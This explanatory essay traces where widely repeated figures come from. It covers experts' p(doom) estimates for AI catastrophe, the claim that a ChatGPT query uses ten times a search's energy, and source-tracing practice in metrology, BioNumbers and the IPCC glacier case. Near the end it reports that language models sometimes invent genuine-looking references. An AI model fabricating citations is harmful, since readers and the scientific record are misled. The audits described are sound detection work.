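Shane Legg's reply in a 2011 interview came close to declining to answer. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, which excerpts a 2017 *Business Insider* article, includes the part about definitions but ends just before the numbers. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes the question, the numbers and the doubt. A popular online table of p(doom) values gives only "c. 5–50%" and dates it May 23, 2025, the day an editor looked up the interview. Legg is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, so readers of the table could easily mistake this for his current view.

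Kruel questioned 37 experts. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, most of those who answered seem to have found extinction from human-level AI implausible, but the lists of personal probabilities include Legg and leave out most of the others. The series was not meant to be treated as strong evidence. One version of its page, *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, which Kruel created under the name XiXiDu, describes it as "unreflective, poorly thought-out".

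The online table gives Jan Leike's p(doom) as 10 to 90 percent, but both numbers came from an interviewer. In 2023, when Leike co-led a safety team at OpenAI, the interviewer told him that they hadn't spent much time on their own p(doom) but guessed it was more than 10 percent and less than 90. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." Psychologists have often found that people's estimates drift towards a number they have just heard, so we can't know what he would have said unprompted. His reply does show that he wasn't confident of either outcome.

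The same table also gives Holden Karnofsky 10 to 90 percent, from an essay he wrote in 2022. The essay assumed that developers would build transformative AI very soon, and Karnofsky said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10 or above 90 percent. He was describing which answers he thought were overconfident.

### Two older numbers

The 19 percent figure that sometimes appears in these debates comes from an informal survey at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters before 2100, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute published the medians. The median was 19 percent for human extinction from any cause and 5 percent for extinction caused by superintelligent AI, the same as for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Quoting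 19 percent as the risk from AI therefore overstates the median AI estimate almost fourfold.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most people.

Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI comes from *The Precipice*, his book of March 2020, where it forms the largest part of his 1 in 6 for all existential catastrophes. In an interview that year he divided it into two steps. He saw about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80 percent chance that humanity would come through that in charge of its future:

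0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1

Both inputs are judgements, but someone who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the total. Ord also explained that his estimates allow for humanity taking the risks more seriously as they grow, so they don't describe what would happen if people carried on as they are. Lists of these estimates rarely mention this. The online table dates his 10 percent to October 2023, when a news story discussed it.

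### A poll of 59 safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people said 70 or more, which pulled the mean up.

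Respondents to this poll at least answered the same question, with a date, but they understood "disempowerment" differently. One excluded futures in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

The summit poll's median is five times the 5 percent that AI Impacts found among machine learning researchers. The people at the summit may know more about the danger, or the difference may come from who was there, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely devote their careers to it and the organisers wouldn't have invited them. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and its write-up includes a warning that the respondents had selected themselves. One commenter complained of an "echo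 chambre" and guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that there was selection but replied that many respondents had probably formed their views before the event.

Disagreement was far wider among the more varied participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk, who included both subject experts and people with good forecasting records. The middle 90 percent of their estimates for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, even after excluding seven people who said zero.

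### Whether people should give numbers at all

The best reason to state a number is that words hide disagreement. Two people can agree that AI poses "a serious risk" when one means 1 percent and the other means 60 percent. A number also makes a view easier to question. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier, so people can ask him what changed.

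Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, gave some of the inputs to his 20 percent estimate. He saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI or humans would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Those two multiply to more than 25 percent, so something else must have lowered his estimate, and a critic can ask what it was. Reasons are useful even without an overall probability. AI Impacts summarised an interview with the researcher Jacob Hilton point by point, including his view that no existing model had shown evidence of seeking power, a judgement that new evidence could clearly change.

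Most published figures have no derivation, but a bare percentage looks like the result of a calculation. Axios observed that inside an AI company, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Huang told Klein that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He was right that the figure has no derivation, and Hinton had already called it a guess. But a confident prediction that nothing will go wrong has no derivation either. Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, but a 10 to 20 percent chance of something happening over the coming decades can't have been proved wrong yet.

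In *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton says he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He says nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. That is true, but people board buses every day with a much smaller chance of crashing, so the comparison works only if the 10 percent is roughly right.

Others argue from a lower threshold. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the world wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of destroying civilisation to get the benefits of AI sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares think 5 percent would easily justify shutting down the whole field. On this view, whether Hinton says 10 or 20 percent matters far less than whether the risk is above 1 percent or below 0.01 percent, as Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, believes.

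Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless object to asking for a single p(doom), because the answer depends on what people do about the danger. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if governments act and 95 percent if they don't, and sees only a 10 percent chance that they will act. The total is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86

Two people might both put the probability of catastrophe at 86 percent, even though one thinks government action could help and the other thinks it would make no difference. Only the first has a reason to campaign for action, but a list shows the same number for both. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if readers assume everyone means what the second person means, high numbers could discourage the efforts that would prevent a disaster. They would prefer several probabilities, each for a different response by society. Their own website lists figures from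 nine people, none of whom gave separate probabilities in this way.

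## The claim that a chatbot query uses ten times the energy of a web search

A chatbot's electricity use can be measured, unlike a personal probability of catastrophe, but the largest AI companies published no such measurements before 2025. Journalists, banks and energy organisations instead repeated an estimate that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. That is enough energy to run a 10-watt light bulb for 18 minutes.

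### Google's figure for a search

The web search figure dates from January 2009, when press reports claimed that a typical Google search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle. Google's *Powering a Google search* (2009), a blog post by senior vice president Urs Hölzle, replied that the average search used 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours. That figure covered the few thousandths of a second each server spent on the query, plus earlier work such as building the search index.

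People already disagreed about what to count. Willison (2009), in *Leo Hickman on the carbon cost of Googling*, noted that the physicist behind the higher estimate seemed to have divided all of Google's emissions by the number of searches, which would include emissions from the company's spare capacity.

Google's post was a reasonable source for 2009, though it gave no breakdown of its figure. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact used the figure to check an August 2019 newspaper column, but warned that it was a decade old and that searches might have become more efficient (Full Fact's *How energy intensive is a Google search?*). Searches might also have become less efficient, because search engines now use the same type of neural network as chatbots.

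### A remark about money

The "ten times" figure comes from John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2023, Reuters' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* reported him as saying that an exchange with a large language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". The article added that fine-tuning would help reduce the expense quickly.

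Hennessy was talking about money. The article is about how chatbots might affect Alphabet's profits, and it mentions electricity only as a cost on top of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Two other figures in the article give the same tenfold ratio. Morgan Stanley estimated that a search cost Google about a fifth of a cent, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that a ChatGPT conversation cost a couple of cents or more.

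In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) object that Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI or to Microsoft, which ran ChatGPT's computers. He may well have known what Google's own language models cost, but people used his remark to make a claim about ChatGPT.

### Where dollars became watt-hours

In October 2023, a commentary in the energy journal *Joule* changed the claim from one about cost to one about energy. In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, Alex de Vries (2023), then a PhD candidate in Amsterdam, combined Hennessy's remark with Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search and concluded that an exchange with a language model used approximately 3 watt-hours. He quoted Reuters' paraphrase of the remark about cost as if it were the Alphabet chairman's own words, and left out the part about the expense falling quickly.

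A tenfold difference in cost implies a tenfold difference in electricity only if electricity makes up the same share of both costs. De Vries's numbers suggest that electricity is a small share of AI's cost. He reported that adding a chatbot to every Google search would take about $100 billion worth of servers, which each year would lose $33 billion in value and use 29.2 terawatt-hours (29.2 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $2.9 billion, less than a tenth of the servers' annual loss in value.

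But de Vries also had a second basis for the figure. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry, had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers to answer 195 million requests a day. At 6.5 kilowatts per server, running around the clock, they would use 564 megawatt-hours a day:

564,000,000 watt-hours / 195,000,000 requests ≈ 2.9 watt-hours per request

De Vries estimated that a chatbot query uses "at most" 2.9 watt-hours, because the calculation assumes that the servers always run at full power. Actual use could be higher, since the estimate leaves out cooling.

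Luccioni and colleagues trace the popular claim only to Hennessy and the 2009 blog post. Those sources explain "3 watt-hours" and "ten times", but most later reports give 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query. That figure must come from the server estimate, so the ChatGPT half of the comparison does have a derivation.

The derivation's weakest input is the assumed answer length. According to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, SemiAnalysis assumed 2,000 tokens per answer, or about 1,500 words (a token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long). In one large set of chatbot conversations, answers averaged under 300 tokens. If answers averaged 500 tokens and energy use fell in proportion, the estimate would fall from 2.9 watt-hours to about 0.7, even on early-2023 hardware.

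De Vries's third piece of support was a measurement of BLOOM, an open language model about as large as GPT-3. It used 914 kilowatt-hours to answer 230,768 requests, or 3.96 watt-hours each. Epoch AI points out that this was a research system with few users, which handled requests one at a time. Commercial chatbots process many together, which takes much less energy per request. The three figures are fairly close, but one was about money, one assumed very long answers and one came from an inefficient setup.

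### From watt-hours to terawatt-hours

In January 2024 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, included the comparison in its *Electricity 2024* report. The blog barnoldlaw, in *Data Centres and Energy* (2024), reproduces the passage. It gives 0.3 watt-hours for a search and 2.9 for a ChatGPT request, without "at most", and says that with 9 billion searches a day this "would require almost 10 TWh of additional electricity in a year". The calculation is

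2.9 × 9 billion × 365 ≈ 9.5 terawatt-hours

This is the total, not the addition. Subtracting the 0.3 watt-hours that each search already used leaves 8.5 terawatt-hours.

In its next paragraph, the IEA says that counting the AI servers sold is a more comprehensive way to forecast demand. Its figures again resemble de Vries's. He had written that the 100,000 servers NVIDIA was expected to deliver in 2023 could use 5.7 to 8.9 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at full capacity. The IEA wrote that NVIDIA had shipped 100,000 units that "consume an average of 7.3 TWh", which is the midpoint of his range. If the number came from there, the IEA again dropped the condition that the servers run at full capacity.

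In May 2024 the comparison appeared in two more influential publications. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that works with power companies, included it in the key messages of *Powering Intelligence* (2024), citing de Vries. Goldman Sachs' *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (2024) opened with it, citing the IEA, and attributed "a coming sea change" in how the world consumes power to that difference.

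News reports then made these look like separate sources. In June, The Star's *Power grab* (2024) attributed the tenfold difference to recent reports by Goldman Sachs and EPRI. The following March, Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews, credited EPRI with the two figures and added the 9 billion searches and nearly 10 terawatt-hours. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles that came up in a search for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and found that 53 gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison. Only five explicitly called for caution or more transparency.

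### What the newer figures count

Epoch AI's estimate from early 2025 is ten times lower, and shows every step. It assumes that GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, uses 100 billion parameters at a time, with two floating-point operations per parameter for each token. A 500-token answer then takes

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ FLOP

An NVIDIA H100 chip running at top speed could do the computation for one answer in about a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve only 10 percent of that speed, so an answer takes one second. Each chip draws up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the power for the server and the building's cooling. Epoch AI assumed an average draw of 70 percent of that, or 1,050 watts, which over one second comes to about 0.3 watt-hours.

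OpenAI gave its own figure that June, when Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* noted that this is about what Google reported for a search in 2009. Altman did not explain how OpenAI had calculated the figure or what it included.

In August 2025, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues published a figure with a documented method in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They measured the power that Google's machines drew while serving its Gemini chatbot and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI's power drain* (2025) reports that the AI chips account for 58 percent of this. The rest goes to ordinary processors and memory, cooling and other overhead, and machines kept idle in case demand rises.

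| Figure | Watt-hours | Type of query | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | At most 2.9 | Average ChatGPT request, assuming 2,000-token answers | Servers at full power | Cooling, training |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 | Typical GPT-4o query with a 500-token answer | Servers at 70 percent power, cooling | Training, long inputs |
| Altman, 2025 | 0.34 | Average ChatGPT query | Not stated | Not stated |
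| Elsworth and colleagues, 2025 | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt | Servers, idle machines, cooling | Training, outside networks, users' devices |

The choice of what to count can affect an energy estimate as much as the choice of chatbot. Elsworth and colleagues calculated that a narrower method, which counts only active AI chips in the most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. They also found that two published methods gave estimates that differed sixfold for the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

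None of the figures with a stated method includes the energy used for training. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months. Answering a billion messages a day at 0.3 watt-hours each takes about 12.5 megawatts, so the training used as much energy as roughly five or six months of answers. Spread over all the messages a model answers in its lifetime, training could add substantially to the energy per query, but asking one more question doesn't increase the energy used for training.

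A different limitation of the median is that multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give total energy use. Suppose 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one uses 40. The median is still 0.24, but the average is 0.64. Epoch AI estimated that a question about a 200-page document could take almost 40 watt-hours, so prompts that use about this much energy are possible. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) notes that Google's analysis also excluded image and video generation.

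These newer figures don't prove that 3 watt-hours was too high for every chatbot in 2024. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year. If so, the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, when Goldman Sachs and EPRI were repeating the figure of 2.9.

They also can't show how a chatbot query compares with a web search today, because they update only the figure for the chatbot. The comparison has become less clear, since many Google searches now return an answer written by a language model.

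### Why total demand can still rise

By 2026 the IEA had replaced its old calculation. Its April report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, says that if simple AI queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres consume. The number of searches had meanwhile grown. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) puts Google's at 16 billion a day, which would use about 2 terawatt-hours a year at Altman's average and 17 at the old figure of 2.9 watt-hours.

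But people now use AI for much more than simple queries. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning at length and carrying out tasks as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. If one request in a thousand uses a thousand times as much energy as each of the others, total energy use almost doubles.

Reasoning models use more energy mainly because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In an informal test by Epoch AI, two early reasoning models produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. One outside estimate for GPT-5 was as high as 40 watt-hours per prompt, though Fast Company Middle East cautions that the estimate did not use internal data.

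Agents can also work for hours on a single instruction, which makes "energy per query" a poor measure of their energy use. By Epoch AI's figures, an agent that kept one H100 chip busy for three hours would use about 3 kilowatt-hours, about as much as 10,000 typical queries. This is only an illustration, because real agents share chips with other users and may spend time waiting.

Some writers still estimate AI's energy use by multiplying a chatbot's energy per request by a number of requests. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union takes 0.2 watt-hours per request and imagines a billion people with ten agents each. It calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but the result depends heavily on how many requests an agent makes and whether those requests resemble a chatbot's.

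### How far the forecasts depended on the old figure

The main forecasts depended very little on the tenfold claim. The IEA expected data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together to use just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2026, up from 460 in 2022. The 10 terawatt-hours from searches would have been about 3 percent of that increase, and the IEA had recommended a different method for forecasting AI's electricity use.

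EPRI used market projections and expert assessments to build four scenarios for American data centres, with yearly growth of 3.7, 5, 10 or 15 percent. The lowest rate came from a financial projection that predated ChatGPT. None of the scenarios required a figure for energy per query.

Goldman Sachs linked the tenfold comparison most strongly to its forecast, but the numbers don't support the link. Its analysts expected AI to add about 200 terawatt-hours a year to electricity demand by 2030. At 2.9 watt-hours per query, that would be 189 billion queries a day, 21 times the number of daily Google searches the IEA had assumed. Goldman Sachs based a later forecast on data-centre construction instead. It expects American data centres to have a capacity of about 95 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and assumes they will use 70 percent of it, or 66 gigawatts.

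The forecasts did not fall when estimates of energy per query did, which suggests that they had not relied on the old figure. EPRI raised its projections by about 60 percent, and now expects data centres to use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030 (Blanford, in *Powering Intelligence*). The IEA's central projection is still close to the one it made in 2025. The agency expects data centres' consumption to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030.

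Showing that a simple question takes 0.3 watt-hours is therefore a good answer to someone who feels guilty about asking one, but it doesn't refute these forecasts. A critic would do better to question how many planned data centres will open and how heavily companies will use them. The IEA itself expects some never to open, and expects shortages of chips and grid connections to limit growth in the near term.

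## Tracing figures to their sources: methods from measurement, biology and climate science

Google's measurement of its chatbot's energy use depended on the accuracy of its power readings. Laboratories document that kind of accuracy with a standard method called metrological traceability. Biologists and climate scientists take many of their figures from other people's publications, so they need different rules. Climate scientists tightened theirs after an embarrassing mistake about Himalayan glaciers.

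### A chain of calibrations

Metrology is the science of measurement, and an international committee, the JCGM, maintains its vocabulary. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability* defines a measurement result as traceable if someone can relate it to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. A calibration compares an instrument with a more accurate one.

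Suppose a technician reports that a rack of servers draws 6.5 kilowatts. The table shows an invented record for that reading.

| Step | Compared with | Date | Uncertainty from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institute's power standard | The definition of the watt | March 2024 | 0.01 percent |
| Calibration laboratory's meter | The national standard | January 2025 | 0.1 percent |
| Data centre's meter | The laboratory's meter | June 2025 | 0.5 percent |
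| Reading of the server rack | The data centre's meter | August 2025 | 1 percent |

If the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.01² + 0.1² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.1 percent

The technician can therefore report 6.5 kilowatts, give or take 0.07.

The record must also specify what the technician measured, for example whether the 6.5 kilowatts includes cooling. According to *A.2 Establishing Metrological Traceability*, a guide to the requirements, each step needs an appropriate method and an agreed way to work out its uncertainty, and the people doing the work must be technically competent. Under the JCGM definition, the record must also state when the laboratory used the reference.

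Only certain references can stand at the top of a traceability chain. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) includes the definition of a unit and the certified value of a reference material among them. A much-cited article would not qualify. The American standards institute, NIST, establishes traceability for its own measurements and leaves other organisations responsible for theirs, so a laboratory can't establish traceability just by buying a calibrated instrument.

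Measurement uncertainty grows at every calibration step from the national standard to the server rack, but a number in a citation cascade tends to lose its range and look more exact as it passes from one publication to the next.

The rule suits physical quantities because a laboratory can repeat the comparison at any time. There is no reference standard for the probability of extinction, and nobody can check a forecast of electricity demand in 2030 until then. Some of a forecast's inputs can still be traceable, such as the power a chip draws today. But a traceable measurement isn't necessarily a measurement of the most useful quantity. Google's researchers got 0.24 watt-hours for a typical prompt by one definition and 0.10 by a narrower one, and better meters wouldn't help anyone decide which figure to compare with a web search.

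### What BioNumbers records

A forecaster who finds a synapse count in a journal can record where it came from, even with no instrument to calibrate. BioNumbers, an online database at Harvard Medical School, does this for thousands of values in biology. Its entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives about 150 trillion for humans. The entry cites the article by the neurologist David Drachman that states the figure, down to the page, column and paragraph. It also quotes Drachman, names the 2003 paper he relied on, and gives the method as stereology.

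Stereology estimates how many objects a solid contains from a small sample of thin slices. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) describes how to count synapses this way. The researchers took one hemisphere at random from each autopsied brain, divided the neocortex into four regions and estimated the volume of each. They stained samples to make the synapses visible, worked out the number per unit of volume, and multiplied this density by the volume to get the total.

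BioNumbers also keeps qualifiers that other sources drop. Its entry *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has* gives 7,000 and includes "neocortical" in the unit. Wikipedia dropped that word when it applied Drachman's average to every neuron in the brain.

The BioNumbers entry *Number of synapses in cortex* records a failed attempt to trace a number. It gives a total of 360 trillion, from a 2005 review article that cited an earlier paper for an average of 29,800 synapses per neuron. According to a note in the entry, the 29,800 was "not found in primary source", and another page gives 1,000 to 10,000 for a typical neuron. At 29,800 synapses per neuron, a total of 360 trillion would require about 12 billion neurons. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, those neurons would have only 12 to 120 trillion.

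Readers of the brain-memory figures never got this kind of warning. But the 360 trillion is still at the top of the entry, and a hurried reader could easily copy it and ignore the note. BioNumbers documents values without certifying them, and some entries have little documentation. For example, *Number of synapses for a "typical" neuron* cites a web page of facts about the brain and gives no method.

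Several entries can also share one source. A second BioNumbers entry for the cortex also gives 150 trillion, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both entries, and the one for 7,000 synapses per neuron, trace back to the same 2003 paper. A reader can discover this in a minute or two because the database lists the primary source for each entry.

The table compares the 150 trillion with synapse counts that people have used to estimate the memory or speed of a whole brain.

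| Estimate | Synapses in the whole brain | Multiple of BioNumbers' figure for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10 trillion | 0.07 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005; Wickman, 2012 | 100 trillion | 0.7 |
| AI Impacts | 180 to 320 trillion | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 500 trillion | 3.3 |
| Merkle, 1989; Tegmark, 2017 | 1,000 trillion | 6.7 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10,000 trillion | 67 |

A whole brain can't have fewer synapses than its cortex, so if the database is right, 10 trillion and 100 trillion are both too low. The 100 trillion figure is the most familiar of these numbers. A blog post from the publisher PLOS calls it a crude estimate that is common in popular articles and teaching tools but that journals don't typically cite.

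AI Impacts' range fits well, but it isn't independent evidence, because the group scaled it up from Drachman's figures. The database could not have helped those writing in the 1980s and 1990s, because the measurements behind its main entry came later. Wickman and Tegmark could have used those measurements.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews climate research for governments. Its 2007 report included a volume on the effects of climate change. One paragraph there described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" as very high if warming continued at its current rate. It also projected that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The paragraph cited a 2005 report by the environmental campaign group WWF.

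A careful reader could have caught two problems in the paragraph without opening the WWF report. The glaciers could not both disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. Himalayan glaciers also cover only about 33,000 square kilometres today, a third of the area that was supposed to remain after the melting.

The WWF report took the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article by the journalist Fred Pearce, who had interviewed the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. Skeptical Science's *Himalayan glaciers* quotes Pearce's account, in which Hasnain said by email that all the glaciers in the central and eastern Himalayas could disappear by 2035. Pearce added that Hasnain had never repeated the prediction in a peer-reviewed journal and now called it "speculative". By the time the prediction reached the IPCC report, "could" had become a very high likelihood and the area had grown to the whole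 Himalayan range. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035*, Hasnain denied ever giving such a date.

Most accounts stop there, but Yale Climate Connections (2010) compared the documents and found a different source for the IPCC's wording. The paragraph closely matches an April 1999 article in *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine. A table of retreating glaciers in the same section of the IPCC report also matches one in the article, including an arithmetic error. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, or about 23 metres a year. Both tables give 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 years instead of 121. The WWF report has the correct rate, so the IPCC's table can't have come from there.

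*Down to Earth* attributed the sentence about area to the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who had predicted in a 1996 paper that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The magazine applied this prediction to Himalayan glaciers and changed 2350 to 2035, presumably by switching digits.

It is less clear whether the date for the glaciers' disappearance has the same origin. The magazine quoted the date from a study by an international commission on snow and ice, then quoted Hasnain separately in support. But Hasnain was the study's only credited author, so one source looked like two. The study was never published, and it contains nothing like the quotation. The journalist may have misremembered an interview with Hasnain, and Kotlyakov's date may or may not have played a part.

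No one knows how text from a magazine article ended up in the IPCC report with a citation to WWF. Yale Climate Connections speculates that an author may have pasted the text in as working notes, and that when a reviewer later asked for more references, someone else may have noticed that the WWF report covered the same subject and cited it.

### How the reviewers' comments went unanswered

The IPCC put the report through two rounds of review and kept every comment, so others could see what had gone wrong. The InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, examined the case in *Climate change assessments* (2010). The inquiry found that six experts had read the section in the first round and none had criticized it.

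The reviewers did better in the second round. David Saltz, an ecologist, wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The writing team replied, "Missed to clarify this one", and left the contradiction in. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed out that some glaciers in the western Himalayas seemed to be growing and supplied references, but the team replied that it could not get hold of them. The InterAcademy Council noted that two of the relevant articles, both peer-reviewed, were at the very least more cautious about the glaciers disappearing.

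A third reviewer complained that the whole section had only one reference. The team replied that it had added more, and one of the additions was the mistaken citation to WWF. The request made the paragraph look better supported, but no one checked what it said. Yale Climate Connections counted eight comments on the section that the team answered by saying it had made revisions, but in five of those cases the text didn't change.

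The volume of comments may explain some of this. The chapter on Asia received 1,553 over the two rounds, and its authors were volunteers on a tight schedule. Review editors were supposed to make sure the authors dealt with the important comments, but the authors had the final say. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who worked on a different volume, says he warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006, before publication.

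In January 2010, nearly three years after publication, the IPCC (2010) admitted that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion that the loss of mountain glaciers would accelerate this century.

Reporters then made new mistakes while describing the old one. The *Daily Mail* blamed WWF for the division error, though WWF had divided correctly. The *New York Times* wrongly quoted the paragraph as using "very likely" for the date, a phrase that has a defined probability in IPCC reports. Yale Climate Connections found no account that covered all the relevant issues without a substantial error.

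### The rules that followed

The InterAcademy Council's inquiry concluded that the IPCC's rules on sources had been adequate but that authors didn't always follow them. Authors who used unpublished or unreviewed material had to assess its quality, supply a copy and label it in the reference list, but the council found few labels in the 2007 report. The IPCC had also urged authors to provide a "traceable account" of how they arrived at their ratings of certainty, but readers often couldn't tell whose judgement a rating reflected.

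Some people who wrote to the inquiry wanted a ban on unreviewed sources, which would have been simpler but would have excluded much of the material the IPCC used. Journal articles made up only 59 percent of the references in the volume on climate impacts in the IPCC's 2001 report, and 36 percent in the volume on reducing emissions. The rest included government statistics, company reports and other material that journals seldom publish.

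The IPCC settled on a partial ban on unreviewed sources. Under the IPCC's *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session* (2010), authors can't use blogs, social media or personal communications as sources of scientific results. They can use newspapers and magazines for limited background if nothing else is available, but not to support a key finding. For other unreviewed sources, authors have to ask who wrote the document and why, who reviewed it, whether other evidence agrees, and why it isn't in a journal. They must also give the IPCC a copy of any source that isn't publicly available, so that reviewers can read it. The IPCC also gave review editors more detailed instructions and began work on a procedure for correcting published errors.

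New guidance on uncertainty came out at about the same time. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define a traceable account as a description of the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind a key finding, and of how far it agrees. The account should also state any assumptions. How precise a finding can be depends on what the authors know:

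- If they don't understand the processes involved, they describe the evidence and the agreement, and assign neither a level of confidence nor a probability.
- If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they can add a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high".
- If they can give a probability, they should have high or very high confidence in it, and must state their assumptions.

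This would have ruled out several statements in the 2007 report besides the one about glaciers. One was the claim that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020", which was labelled "high confidence" despite weak evidence. The InterAcademy Council observed that the words "up to" arguably make such a statement impossible to refute.

The IPCC's next report projected that the glaciers would shrink by 45 percent by 2100 with 1.8°C of warming and by 68 percent with 3.7°C, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”*. Chris Field, who helped lead the report, said the authors had tried to "quadruple check everything". They also had more research to draw on. A glaciologist recalls in The Conversation that the scandal prompted a flurry of new studies, including the writer's own.

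It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rules. A fair test would compare random samples of citations from before and after 2010, and one corrected paragraph that everybody was watching is much weaker evidence. The IPCC still used the 2010 framework in its sixth report, so it evidently thinks the guidance works. But authors have applied the wording inconsistently, and many confuse "confidence" with "likelihood".

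The rules also do little about selective citation. In an article from AEI, an American think tank, a researcher complains that the sixth report cited one study showing a rising trend in hurricane damage, adjusted for growth in wealth, and did not reflect the wider literature. This is his own field of research, so he isn't a neutral judge. But if he is right, checking the citation would not have revealed the problem.

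### Automated checks

Software can check far more references than any reviewer, and the need for such checks is growing because language models sometimes invent references that look genuine. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the change in the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference.

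| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The software looked up each reference in PubMed and three other databases. According to Practical Neurology, the software classed a reference as fabricated if no database contained it, and as an error if the publication was real but had the wrong identifier. The team used AI to avoid counting references as fabricated just because they had unusual formatting, such as a shortened title. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

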